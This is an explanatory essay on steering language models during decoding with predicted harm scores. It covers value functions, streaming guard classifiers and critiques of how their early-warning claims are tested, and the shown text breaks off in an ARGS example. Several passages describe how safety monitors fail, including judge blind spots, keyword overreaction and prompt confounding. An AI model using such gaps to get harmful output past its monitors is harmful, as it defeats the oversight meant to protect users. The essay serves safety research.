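# Predicting harm from unfinished text to steer a language model as it writes

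## What it means to score an unfinished response

Decoding-time steering methods change what a language model writes as it writes, without changing the model's weights. Developers more often make a model safer by training it further, for instance on human preferences between pairs of answers. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) points out that this training is costly and can damage the model's existing abilities. Developers also have to repeat it whenever the model or the safety goal changes. Steering needs only a second program that scores the partial response and a rule that uses the score to choose what comes next.

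An unfinished response is hard to score because the score may describe either the text so far or the text to come, and the two can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A half-written reply can seem harmless but go on to give instructions that hurt somebody, while one that opens with an alarming word can turn out to be a warning.

### From tokens to finished text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the part of the response written so far (together, the prefix), the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A sampling program draws one token, adds it to the prefix and runs the model again, until an end token comes up or the response reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole response y with n tokens is the product of the steps:

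p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × … × p(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Every factor also depends on the prompt. The model behind p, with its weights unchanged, is the base model.

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat text generation as a walk down a tree. The prompt is the root, each next token is a branch, and each finished response is a leaf. Their experiments cover mathematics and general knowledge, not harmful text, but the tree is the same for any subject. They separate methods that score leaves from methods that score unfinished prefixes. Scoring leaves is conceptually simple: the model finishes several responses, and the method keeps a good one. Scoring prefixes can avoid the computation needed to finish bad responses, but it requires a prediction about text the model has not yet written.

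Scoring an unfinished response is difficult because safety labels usually come from a judge, a classifier or rule that labels only finished responses as safe (1) or harmful (0). Einbinder and colleagues use Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, as the judge and give it a written instruction. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) describe the problem this creates for chat products that display tokens as they are generated. The operator must either hold back the reply until the check finishes or show users text that may turn out to be unsafe.

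### The target distribution

What should a perfectly steered model write? "The safest possible response" is a poor answer, since it would mostly produce refusals. The methods in this area more often aim to keep the base model's habits and change only how often each response appears, according to its final score. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, write the goal in this form:

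target(y) = p(y) × s(y) / Z

Here s(y) is the final score and Z is the sum of p(y) × s(y) over all possible responses, which makes the target probabilities add up to one. With a judge that outputs 0 or 1, harmful responses get zero probability, safe ones keep their proportions to each other, and Z is the probability that the unsteered base model produces a safe response. In a softer version, s(y) is e^λ for a safe response and 1 for a harmful one. Harmful responses then stay possible, but their probability relative to safe ones falls by a factor of e^λ. Einbinder and colleagues derive that form by trading off expected safety against the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the steered distribution has moved from the base model's. The 0-or-1 version is enough for most of the argument.

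Suppose somebody asks how to get rid of a neighbour's dog that barks all night. The base model opens with one of two sentences and then writes the rest freely. With probability 0.8, it writes sentence A, "There are several quiet ways to solve this." With probability 0.2, it writes sentence B, "Poisoning a dog is a crime and a horrible death for the animal." The response ends safely 60% of the time after A and 95% of the time after B. A surface score, which measures how safe the text looks so far, would still be higher for A, because A is bland and B mentions poison.

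| First sentence | Base probability | Probability of a safe ending | Surface score | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 71.6% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 28.4% |

The last column follows from the others. Safe responses that begin with A have total probability 0.8 × 0.60 = 0.48, and those that begin with B have 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. Z is the sum, 0.67, so the shares are 0.48 / 0.67 for A and 0.19 / 0.67 for B.

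The target still begins with A 71.6% of the time. Although A leads to nearly all the harm (0.32 of the 0.33 probability of a harmful response), it also leads to most of the safe responses, and the target is the base model's behaviour with the harmful endings removed. After A, the target includes only the 60% of continuations that end well. The 71.6% describes only the target's first sentence, so it can't be used to decide how to write the rest.

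Z is easy to calculate in the example with two opening sentences. For real text, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a response of 100 tokens give about 10^470 possible responses, which is too many to sum over. One exact method avoids the sum by drawing complete responses from the base model and discarding them until the judge accepts one. This takes 1/Z attempts on average, or about 1.5 in the example. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), which covers theory and tasks such as generating balanced brackets and Python tests, shows how badly this method can scale. In some problems, the computation needed to work with whole responses grows at least as fast as 2 to the power of the response length, while the corresponding factor for a single step stays at 2 or below.

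Working step by step would therefore take much less computation, if we knew how to weight each step. The right weight for a next token depends on all the finished responses beyond it in the tree, and the base model's next-token probabilities don't reflect how the judge would label those responses.

### Value

The value of a prefix is the probability that the base model, continuing from that prefix, ends with a response the judge labels safe. If the judge gives scores other than 0 and 1, the value is the expected final score. In the example, the value is 0.60 after A and 0.95 after B. Einbinder and colleagues call this quantity the value function, and for Zhao and colleagues it is, up to a constant, the optimal "twist". *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* uses the complement, the probability that the finished text will be toxic, and discourages each token in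 proportion to it.

The value of the prompt alone is Z, since both are the probability that the model's response will be safe. The value of a finished response is its label, 0 or 1, because nothing remains to predict.

Between those ends, value obeys an averaging property:

V(prefix) = Σ p(a | prefix) × V(prefix + a), summed over all next tokens a

To continue from a prefix, the base model draws one token and then continues from the longer prefix. The chance of a safe ending is therefore the average of the chances after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The same holds for sentences. The model writes A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so the value of the prompt is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.67. The value falls to 0.60 if the model writes A and rises to 0.95 if it writes B, but the average change is zero. A process with this property is called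 a martingale.

Exact values would solve the sampling problem. At each step, draw token a with probability

p(a | prefix) × V(prefix + a) / V(prefix)

By the averaging property, these numbers add up to one. Multiplying them along a whole response cancels the intermediate values, leaving the final label in the numerator and the value of the prompt in the denominator. The product is the target, p(y) × s(y) / Z. Rohatgi and colleagues prove in general that this is exact, and spend most of their paper on what goes wrong when the values are only approximately right.

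Value describes what the base model is likely to do, not the best it could do. Rohatgi and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote, noting that reinforcement learning usually works with the best outcome still reachable. That best outcome would be nearly useless as a safety warning. Almost any harmless prefix can still end safely, if only by the model breaking off and apologising, so the best reachable label would be 1 nearly everywhere.

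### What exact values would guarantee

The value of a prefix is an average over its possible next tokens, so at least one of those tokens leads to a value at least as high. If a rule always picks such a token, the value never falls. A prompt with a positive value therefore leads to a finished response with a positive value. A finished response can only have a value of 0 (unsafe) or 1 (safe), so this one must be safe.

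This holds no matter how late the harm would otherwise have appeared or how innocent the earlier text looked, as long as the base model has some chance of answering the prompt safely. A fixed threshold works for the same reason. Einbinder and colleagues study a filter that allows a token only if the resulting value is at least some threshold c. Working backwards from the last token, they prove that the chance of a safe ending under the filter never drops below c. With exact values and 0-or-1 labels, a safe ending is guaranteed once the value is at or above a positive c. Each value is the average of the values that could follow it, so at least one next token is always allowed, and the last allowed token must complete a response of value 1.

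Delayed harm, then, is no obstacle in principle. It comes in through two practical gaps.

The larger problem is that nobody has exact values. Rohatgi and colleagues note that computing them is typically intractable, so people use a heuristic or train a predictor on sampled continuations. Such a predictor would converge on the true value if it had unlimited data and a model flexible enough to represent it. Real predictors are trained on finite samples with imperfect optimisation, and they often have the wrong functional form.

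The other gap is that a good token is guaranteed to exist somewhere in the vocabulary, but most decoding programs check only a handful of candidates. Suppose a prefix has value 0.5, and one rare token with probability 0.01 makes a safe response certain, while every other token lowers the value to about 0.495. Ten draws from the base model miss the rare token about 90% of the time. The loss at that step is tiny, but such losses can add up over the hundreds of steps in a long response.

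The guarantee also does not cover the quality of the text. A rule that never lets the value fall may produce dull or evasive text, and it generally does not sample from the target distribution, under which the value can fall and then recover.

### How the text looks and where it is going

A surface score is easier to define than a value because it measures only whether the text so far is unsafe, not how the response might continue. Kavumba and colleagues illustrate the difference with the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a detector that looks for text that is already unsafe may pass it. A forecast should give it a high risk if the likely continuations are harmful.

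Published detectors fall on both sides of this distinction, and their training labels usually show which side. Kavumba and colleagues built StreamGuard, which estimates something close to a value with its sign reversed. For each training prefix, they sampled 16 rollouts (complete continuations), four from each of four models, scored each finished text with a safety classifier, and used the average as the label. This avoids the common mistake of copying the whole response's label onto every prefix, which would count openings such as "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they began a harmful reply. *ForeSight* (2026) predicts the harm label of the finished response from the model's internal state after a single token. An ideal predictor trained that way would output one minus the value, given the information in that state.

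Kavumba and colleagues characterise the target of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a guard model from Alibaba's Qwen team, as the first prefix that is already explicitly unsafe. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) addresses the mismatch between labels that describe a whole exchange and a detector that must work partway through it. Its training loss concentrates on the positions where the detector is most confident of harm, so the detector isn't penalised for calling an innocent opening harmless, even when the exchange turns harmful later. This is sensible for a tool meant to stop harmful output, but it removes the training pressure to forecast harm.

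*TRACE* (2026) uses a detector that outputs a hazard qᵢ at each token, and it calculates the running risk as one minus the product of all the terms (1 − qᵢ). This number can never fall. An exact probability of a harmful ending must equal its average over the possible next tokens, so if no next token can lower it, none can raise it either, and it stays constant. The running risk makes more sense as the chance that something harmful has already appeared. If a response opens with an alarming sentence but turns into a warning, the running risk would stay high even though an accurate forecast of the ending would fall.

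The distinction also affects what counts as a mistake. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) introduces a benchmark on which a detector should not flag a harmless prefix but should flag unsafe content promptly when it appears. Some test items take a prefix that came before harmful text and give it a safe continuation, to show that the same words can lead to either. An accurate value estimate for such a prefix would lie between those for safe and harmful text, and if it fell below the alarm threshold, the benchmark would record a false alarm. That scoring is reasonable for an operator who must decide when to cut off a reply. But a program choosing the next token needs a forecast of whether harm will follow, and a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that it has one.

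### Three kinds of delayed harm

The onset of harm is the first point at which the text written so far contains it. *SingProbe Technical Report* argues that a label on a single token means little, because harm often arises from the combination of words and their context. Its annotation method extends a response one sentence at a time and labels each prefix, and the first unsafe prefix marks the onset. Harm is delayed when the onset comes late, after a prefix that reads as harmless. Existing datasets contain little delayed harm. *SingProbe Technical Report* finds that most of their unsafe responses turn harmful near the start. Kavumba and colleagues test timing on a set of 813 unsafe responses, and the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of them.

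Late harm can have quite different causes, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes harm can still be avoided at the last token. For example, a reply might correctly explain how to vote and end with the hour at which polling stations close. The last token is either the right hour or a wrong one that makes people arrive too late to vote. Just before that token, the value is between 0 and 1, and the choice of token moves it to 0 or 1. The steering program doesn't need to predict harm at this point, because each candidate is a finished response that the judge can label directly. The program only needs to have the right hour among its candidates.

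In other cases the outcome is close to certain well before it shows, and these are the cases where an accurate forecast matters most. Suppose a reply about a private individual gives her employer in the first paragraph, her gym in the second, the evenings she trains in the third and her walk home in the fourth. Each fact looks innocuous on its own, but together they would help a stalker find her. A surface score that treats the facts separately stays high almost to the end. The value drops earlier, when the base model becomes likely to supply the remaining facts. It seldom drops to exactly zero before the onset, since the model could still stop or change the subject, but a safe ending may be so improbable that ordinary sampling will not produce it. A method that never revises earlier tokens then depends on sampling that rare ending. Other methods keep several partial responses in reserve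 or return to an earlier point.

The remaining possibility is that the judge labels a harmful response safe, so the exact value with respect to that judge is 1 at the end. The guarantees above still hold but don't help, because "safe" in all of them means "safe according to the judge". Hariri and colleagues warn that an incomplete checker can let through more false positives as the number of samples grows, so more searching can make the problem worse.

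How often judges err depends on the test. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged responses that are truly harmful) with recall (the share of harmful responses flagged). A perfect score is 1. *SingProbe Technical Report* compares classifiers on finished responses, and their average scores over eight benchmarks range from 0.61 to 0.87. The Qwen team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares ten classifiers on a dataset called SafeRLHF and finds scores from about 0.43 to 0.71. A low F1 can reflect false alarms as well as missed harm. It can also reflect disagreement over borderline content, since *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows that datasets and classifiers follow different policies on it. The Qwen team added a separate "Controversial" label for this reason. Still, if precision and recall were both 0.87, the best classifier in the first comparison would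 miss about one harmful response in eight.

Experiments can miss this kind of failure completely. Einbinder and colleagues use the same Llama model to label their training data and to grade the harmlessness of the steered output, so any harm that model consistently fails to detect is missing from both the labels and the grades.

### Bias and variance

The error in a score can come from bias or variance, which have different remedies. Bias is a systematic error that repeating the measurement doesn't remove. Variance is the scatter between runs that comes from using few samples.

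If the true value after sentence A is 0.60, the share of 16 rollouts from the base model that end safely is right on average but has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so estimates near 0.5 or 0.7 are common. With four rollouts, there is a 13% chance that all of them end safely and A appears perfectly safe. More rollouts reduce this variance, but halving the standard deviation takes four times as many.

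Suppose the rollouts come from a more cautious model that ends safely after A 85% of the time. A thousand rollouts would then give a steady estimate of 0.85, but the base model would still end safely only 60% of the time. Kavumba and colleagues face a version of this problem when choosing which models should write their continuations. A model that refuses too readily hides the risk, and they use a mixture of models partly to depend less on the quirks of any one. Using a surface score in place of a value is an extreme case of the same error. In the example, the score is too high by 0.35 for A and too low by 0.35 for B, with no scatter.

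A sampler's target is a whole distribution. In the long run, 71.6% of an unbiased sampler's responses would begin with A. The base model's figure is 80%, a bias of 8.4 percentage points that more repetitions will not remove. Small batches also vary by chance, so in 100 responses from a perfect sampler, the share that begins with A would still vary by four or five points.

Suppose we draw K complete responses from the base model and score them. Zhao and colleagues set out the standard result that the average score is an unbiased estimate of Z for any K, even K = 1. But picking one of the K responses with probability proportional to its score gives a biased sample, which only approximates a draw from the target. When K is 1, the output is an ordinary base-model response. The approximation improves as K grows, but we have to generate K responses to deliver one.

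## Tests of whether a score on harmless text predicts later harm

A real steering program has only an imperfect score to work with. Before the onset of harm, such a score helps only if it differs between harmless prefixes that lead to harm and those that don't. Ant Group tested this directly in *SingProbe Technical Report* (August 2026). The team took responses that were still harmless, recorded a detector's score, let the base model continue, and counted how often the result was harmful. All the experiments in this section use safety data, not reasoning or synthetic tasks.

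### Scores on 500 harmless prefixes

SingProbe is a probe, a small classifier that reads the base model's hidden states (the internal numbers the model computes anyway while it writes). It reads three layers and outputs an unsafety score after every token, which slows the writing by less than 0.5%. The test used Ling-3.0-flash as the base model, with its weights frozen.

The team collected 500 pairs of a user's question and the opening of a response, with each opening annotated as safe. Of these pairs, 350 came from unsafe source examples and 150 from safe ones. The team recorded the probe's score at the last token of each opening, before sampling anything further. Ling-3.0-flash then generated eight independent rollouts from each prefix, and a separate guard model, YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B, labelled each finished response safe or unsafe. The fraction of the eight labelled unsafe estimates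 one minus the prefix's value, based on the guard model's labels.

Of the 4,000 responses, 12.03% were unsafe. When the team grouped the prefixes by score, the unsafe rate was about 2% in the lowest group and rose across the upper groups from 8% to 14%, 16%, 20% and 43%.

The annotations marked all 500 openings as harmless, so the probe could not have produced this pattern by reacting to harm already in the text. The mix of sources doesn't explain it either. Even if every unsafe response had come from the 350 unsafe sources, their average rate would be only 17% (481 of 2,800), far below 43%, so the score must reflect more than where an opening came from.

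The probe's scores could still reflect the user's question rather than the opening, because the hidden state at the last token depends on both. Ling-3.0-flash may answer some harmful questions more readily than others, and a probe that detected those questions would show the same rising pattern whatever the opening contained. The team could have checked this against SingProbe's scores for the intent of the question, but the test includes no such comparison.

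A score that depends only on the question can't steer the model, because all the candidate next tokens follow the same question and so get the same score. The exact sampling rule favours a token only as far as that token raises the value, so the steered model would write exactly as the base model would. Such a score could still help an operator decide which conversations to watch.

### What eight rollouts can show

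Eight rollouts are too few to estimate the risk of a single prefix well. If the true chance of later harm is 1%, all eight end safely 92% of the time (0.99⁸), giving an estimated risk of zero. At the overall average risk of 12%, all eight still end safely 36% of the time. Eight safe endings are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any true rate up to about 31%. The team would have needed about 300 rollouts per prefix to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe ending at a true rate of 1%.

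Averaging over a group removes much of this noise. A group of 80 prefixes, for example, would contribute 640 rollouts, so the rise from 2% to 43% is unlikely to be due to chance. But the average doesn't show how risk varies within a group. The published 2% rate in the lowest group could mean that every prefix there carried a 2% risk, or that one in twenty carried a 40% risk and the rest none. In the second case, the probe would have missed some quite dangerous prefixes.

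### Dropping the high-scoring branches

In a second test, the team used the score to choose between continuations. They picked 16 harmless prefixes, or roots, for which three to five of the first eight rollouts had been unsafe, so that both outcomes were possible. From each root, Ling-3.0-flash wrote 24 different 64-token chunks, making 384 branches. The team recorded the probe's score at the end of each chunk and sampled eight finished responses from there, 3,072 in total. They then simulated dropping the highest-scoring branches and measured the unsafe rate among the rest.

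They compared this with dropping branches at random, averaged over 200 random orders, and with an "oracle" that drops the branches whose continuations turned out to be unsafe most often.

| Branches dropped | Unsafe rate, random | Unsafe rate, by probe score | Unsafe rate, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 90% | about 0.76 | about 0.22 | falling towards 0 |

At 50%, the probe does as well as the oracle, but this is weaker evidence of forecasting than it seems. The whole pool averages 0.76 and the half that remains averages 0.53, so the dropped half must average about 0.99, which means nearly every continuation of those 192 branches was unsafe. In the first test, even the highest-scoring group of harmless prefixes reached only 43%. The most likely explanation is that many of the chunks already contained harm, since 64 tokens are enough for two or three sentences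 and the safety annotations covered only the roots. For those branches, the probe only had to detect harm that was already there, not predict it.

The probe is worse than the oracle at ranking the less dangerous branches. Part of that gap is an artefact, because the oracle picks branches using the same eight outcomes it is graded on. A branch with a true unsafe rate of 20% produces eight safe endings 17% of the time, and the oracle would keep it as if it were perfectly safe.

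The starting rate of 0.76 is also strange. The roots had shown unsafe rates between 0.375 and 0.625, and a prefix's value is the average of the values that follow it, so fresh continuations should have been unsafe at close to the roots' true rates. If anything, those were lower than the measured rates, because the team selected the roots for high counts from a pool that averaged 12%, and some of those counts must have been high by luck. *SingProbe Technical Report* does not explain the discrepancy. One possible cause is the requirement that the 24 chunks differ from one another. Refusals often repeat the same wording, so discarding duplicates would mostly discard safe branches.

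I would therefore trust the pruning test as evidence that dropping high-scoring branches reduces harm, which is useful for any program that keeps several branches. The first test is better evidence that the score predicts later harm, even though it doesn't compare the score with one based on the question alone.

### Labels that mark the onset

Streaming guards are detectors that run alongside a chat model so that operators can cut off a harmful reply partway through. Because of their training labels, most of them learn to recognise harm once it is present.

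Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, describe a guard of this kind with 0.8 billion parameters. Every unsafe response in its training data has its onset marked to the exact character. They use this position to label every prefix. Tokens before the onset get 0, and tokens from the onset to the end get 1. All tokens in a safe response get 0. The training loss excludes prompt tokens and any response on which two judges disagreed. Where a response turns from safe to unsafe, the 16 tokens on either side of the onset count five times as much as the others in the first phase of training and three times as much in the second, because they teach the guard when to flag a response.

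The reply from the previous section that reveals a woman's employer, gym, training evenings and walk home illustrates how this differs from a value label. Suppose one training response gives all four facts, and we also know how often the base model's continuations from each point would end harmfully.

| Text so far | Onset label | Label copied from the final verdict | Share of continuations that end harmfully |
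|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Employer and gym | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Employer, gym and evenings | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| All four facts | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

The last column is one minus the value. The verdict column marks a harmless sentence about an employer as unsafe, but other training responses may open with the same sentence and end safely, and the sentence is labeled 0 in those. A predictor trained on enough responses with this opening would learn the average label, 0.10. It couldn't learn this average from onset labels, because they depend only on whether the text so far is harmful, so the sentence is labeled 0 in every response that opens with it.

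In symbols, if a response is harmful exactly when it has an onset and later text cannot undo the harm, then

1 − V(prefix) = [1 if harm is already present, otherwise 0] + P(harm begins later | prefix)

where the second term counts only prefixes that are still harmless. A guard trained on onset labels learns the first term. A forecast of delayed harm is the second term, and the onset labels set it to zero on purpose.

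The Qwen team behind Qwen3Guard-Stream started with labels much closer to a value. According to *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the team sampled continuations of each prefix from several language models and flagged the prefix if at least 85% of the finished responses were unsafe or controversial. They worried that this would label harmless tokens unsafe, because some models produce harmful text whatever the prefix. So they told a second judge, Qwen3-235B-A22B, to assess only the text present in each flagged prefix and not to predict what follows. A prefix counts as unsafe only if both steps flag it. The first step forecasts harm and applies an 85% cutoff, but the second removes most of that forecast from the final label. This is a sensible choice for an operator who doesn't want to interrupt harmless text, but it makes the detector less suitable for choosing between harmless prefixes.

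*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains the first ten tokens of every response towards "benign" and the last ten towards the final verdict, with penalties meant to keep the score steady and stop it from falling in between. This assumes that risk starts at zero and only goes up, whereas a value can start low and recover. To anticipate rising risk, the detector also pushes its internal state further in the direction it has just moved. In use, this push is 1/2048 of the last movement, too small to act as much of a forecast.

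Like Constitutional Classifiers++, SingProbe learns from whole-response labels but gives more weight to tokens that already score high. During training, safe responses therefore lower the score of a harmless opening more than harmful responses raise it. The Ant Group team trained four versions of the probe on the same data and base model and compared their average AUC over three benchmarks. AUC measures how often a randomly chosen harmful token outscores a randomly chosen safe one. The version that gave every token the response's label with equal weight reached 0.923. SingProbe's loss and a reproduction of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ loss both reached 0.948, and a reproduction of Kelp reached 0.919.

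The equal-weight version does worse than SingProbe at detection, but its training target is the closest of the four to a value, so it might well predict later harm better. We don't know, because the team ran the rollout test only with SingProbe's own loss.

### How early the guards raise an alarm

Papers on streaming guards often report how much of a harmful response the guard reads before raising an alarm. This amount can be very small, but it is weak evidence of forecasting unless we know where the harm began.

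The Streaming Content Monitor is a typical case. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained it on FineHarm, a set of about 29,000 responses with a label on each token. A language model first marked the harmful sentences, and a program then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in them as harmful. The monitor stops a response after flagging a set number of tokens. On average, it stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens. It caught about half of them within the first 10% and over 80% within the first 30%. The 7-billion-parameter version reached a macro F1 of 0.97, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign responses.

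But the harm in FineHarm also starts early. Harmful responses to harmful prompts average about 21 sentences, and 46% of them are harmful. If the harmful sentences were scattered at random, the first would appear around the second sentence, about 10% of the way in. We would expect an average alarm at 18% of the way in from a detector that waits until a few harmful words have appeared.

Qwen3Guard-Stream was tested with a measure tied more closely to where the harm begins. Human annotators marked the first unsafe or controversial sentence in each of 813 responses, and the guard's first flagged token fell inside that sentence in nearly 86.0% of cases. On another 569 responses, which included a reasoning model's thinking before its answer, the guard detected the problem within 128 tokens in about 66.8% of cases. However, in what appears to be the same set of 813, Kavumba and colleagues found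 that the marked sentence was the first sentence of the response 91% of the time. A rule that raised an alarm in the first sentence of every response would therefore beat the guard on the first measure. That rule would also interrupt every safe response, but the measure doesn't count such false alarms because the set contains no safe responses.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that checks the response after each sentence and was trained partly on incomplete responses. For five benchmarks, the paper reports the share of tokens the guard reads before its first alarm and the average number of tokens saved by stopping there. We can estimate how many tokens the guard had read from these two figures.

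| Benchmark | Share of tokens read | Tokens saved | Tokens read (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 26.69% | 64 | about 23 |
| Safe-RLHF | 18.73% | 90 | about 21 |
| XSTest | 7.15% | 253 | about 20 |
| WildGuardTest | 4.67% | 451 | about 22 |
| StreamSafe | 9.00% | 164 | about 16 |

The calculation is approximate because it applies the average share to a response of average length. By this estimate, the guard raises its alarm after about 20 tokens on every benchmark, while the share of the response it has read by then varies by a factor of almost six and is smaller where responses are longer. It caught 76% of the unsafe BeaverTails responses and 96% of those in Safe-RLHF within the first sentence. On average over the five benchmarks, it flagged 7.41% of the safe responses at some point. The results count sentences from the beginning of the response, not from the onset of harm,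 so an alarm in the first sentence may be a forecast or may reflect harm already in that sentence.

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared where three guards first raised an alarm in a response with where explicitly harmful content began. They sampled 300 responses from safety benchmarks and had human annotators mark the tokens with explicitly harmful content. Their own guard's alarms followed roughly the same distribution as the marked onsets. The alarms of Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor (7 or 8 billion parameters each) came systematically earlier, with many more near the beginning of the response. Fang and colleagues argue that these two guards have overfitted to individual keywords and stop responses before anything unsafe appears.

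They are judging competitors here, on a sample that may favor their own method. They chose responses in which the unsafe spans were easy to locate, and their guard looks for internal features that respond strongly to particular words or short phrases. A plot of alarm positions also doesn't match each alarm to its own response, so a guard could be early on half the responses and late on the other half and still produce the right overall curve. The result is compatible with the Qwen team's 86%, since an alarm on the first word of a harmful sentence counts as a hit when annotators mark sentences and as premature when they mark words.

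Early alarms on this test may not be mistakes because, from the description, all 300 responses appear to contain unsafe text. A perfect forecaster would also raise its alarm before the unsafe text begins, so the test can't distinguish it from a guard that overreacts to keywords.

### Forecast, keyword or harmful prompt

An alarm raised before the harmful text begins can come from a real forecast of how the response will continue, or it can be a reaction to an alarming word or a harmful prompt. The prompt is the most serious confounder because, in most datasets, it reveals so much about whether the response will be harmful.

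In FineHarm, a response's label can often be predicted from its prompt alone. Of the dataset's 12,837 harmful responses, 12,677 answer harmful prompts. Its benign responses comprise 6,091 answers to harmful prompts and 10,154 answers to harmless ones. On the whole dataset, a rule that calls a response harmful whenever its prompt is harmful would catch 98.8% of the harmful responses, and 68% of the responses it flagged would be harmful. Its macro F1 would be about 0.78. The Streaming Content Monitor scores 0.97, so it must use the response as well. Telling harmful from benign answers to harmful prompts may often be easy, though. The benign answers average 163 words against 416 for the harmful ones, and many are probably refusals, which are usually recognisable from their first few words.

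Lenin and colleagues used matched pairs to test whether their guard relied on the prompt. Each of the 332 pairs has one prompt and two responses, one that turns harmful midway and one that stays safe. The guard is correct on a pair if it raises an alarm only on the unsafe response. After the first phase of training, it did this for 13.9% of the pairs. It raised an alarm on both responses in 45.8% of pairs and on neither in 40.4%, and it never flagged the safe response alone. On the unsafe responses, its median first alarm came 40 tokens before the harmful text began.

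Lenin and colleagues conclude from the safe twins that the guard was mostly reacting to the prompt, which the twins share. Without that comparison, an alarm 40 tokens early would have looked like an impressive prediction. They found similar evidence on ordinary benchmarks with an intermediate version of the guard. At the first token of a safe response, when the guard had read almost nothing but the prompt, its score averaged 0.59 on responses it would later flag falsely and 0.24 on the others. The guard could do well in training without waiting for the response, because only 2.2% of the 144,721 unsafe responses in the first phase contained any safe text before the harm.

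An alarm driven by the prompt can be a correct forecast. If the base model answers a prompt harmfully half the time, a risk score of 0.5 is right for both twins at the start. As the twins diverge, their scores should too, but a guard that keeps responding to the prompt will miss the difference.

To correct the problem, they trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 more responses, in which each safe response is matched with an unsafe one, and averaged the weights of the two versions. Average F1 over six benchmarks rose from 72.8 to 83.6. In an earlier attempt, accuracy on the matched pairs rose from 13.9% to 88%, but F1 on the benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. One model had written the safe responses and another the unsafe ones, so the guard could tell them apart partly by style. A forecasting test that takes its harmful and harmless openings from different models would have the same flaw.

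Testing whether keywords cause false alarms requires different controls. Fang and colleagues show a few cases in which Qwen3Guard-Stream raises a false alarm even when it receives the response without the prompt. The response's own words must cause those alarms, but there are too few examples to show how common this is. Twins with similar vocabulary test this more systematically, because a word that appears in both can't explain an alarm on only one of them.

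Li, Sheng and colleagues give an example of a cue that falls between a keyword and a forecast. A response condemns poaching, then continues with "However, for those who are determined" and a guide to doing it. Their monitor gives weight to the "However", before the harmful part begins. The word is a useful warning here, but in another response it might introduce legal alternatives. Only a comparison of many such responses would show whether the monitor distinguishes the two uses.

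SingStreamBench, the Ant Group benchmark that gives some harmless openings a safe continuation, has other similar controls. Some items pair a harmful question with a safe refusal, to catch guards that react to the question. Others put background information, a disclaimer or answers to harmless questions before the harmful part. On the 210 items that people checked by hand, SingProbe's AUC over individual tokens was 0.960, against 0.868 to 0.890 for four configurations of Qwen3Guard-Stream. This is good evidence that the probe reacts to the response and not just to the question when harm is present. It doesn't show the same for the scores on harmless prefixes in the rollout test, because a high AUC requires only that safe tokens score below harmful ones, not that differences among safe tokens predict later harm.

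The rollout test needs these controls on the harmless prefixes themselves. The simplest is a prompt-only baseline, which would show how much of the rise from 2% to 43% is already explained by the score before the response begins. A better control would collect several harmless openings for the same prompt and check whether the higher-scoring ones lead to more harm. This would remove the prompt's influence completely, and it matches the comparison a program makes when it chooses a token. The pruning test comes closest, with 24 branches from each root, but its branches may already contain harm.

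Tests should also group results by how far ahead the harm begins. A score that rises five tokens before the harm may be enough to cut off a reply, but a program that cannot revise earlier tokens may need the warning several sentences ahead. None of these papers compares forecasts from harmless text with a prompt-only baseline or groups them by distance to the start of the harm.

Suitable data are hard to find. About half or more of the unsafe responses turn harmful midway in the matched pairs and the corrective training data of Lenin and colleagues. The onset of harm is exact in the corrective data because a model generated the safe and harmful parts separately. But text assembled this way may lack the early signs of harm that a response written in one go might contain. A fair test needs responses that a model wrote in one go and that turned harmful late, with rollouts from the model that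 the program will steer.

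## ARGS: choosing each token with a reward model built for finished responses

To choose the next token, a steering program has to compare prefixes that differ by a single token. Training a scorer for this takes work, but developers who train chat models on human preferences usually build a reward model first, a network that reads a prompt and a finished response and outputs a score for how much people would like the response. *ARGS* (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) ran such a model on unfinished text, once for every candidate token. It is the classic example of greedy decoding with a reward model and was still used as a baseline in 2026.

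### One step of the method

At each step, ARGS takes the k tokens that the base model considers most likely, adds each one to the prefix and runs the reward model on the k extended prefixes. Each candidate token a gets the score

score(a) = log p(a | prefix) + w × r(prefix + a)

where r is the reward and w is a weight chosen in advance. The program keeps the token with the highest score and starts again. With w = 0, it simply writes the base model's most likely token every time.

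Take the earlier question about the neighbour's barking dog, and suppose the response so far is "You could start by". With k = 3 and w = 1.5, one step might look like this:

| Candidate | Base probability | Log-probability | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| giving | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.2 | −0.39 |
| talking | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.9 | 0.15 |
| moving | 0.20 | −1.61 | −1.0 | −3.11 |

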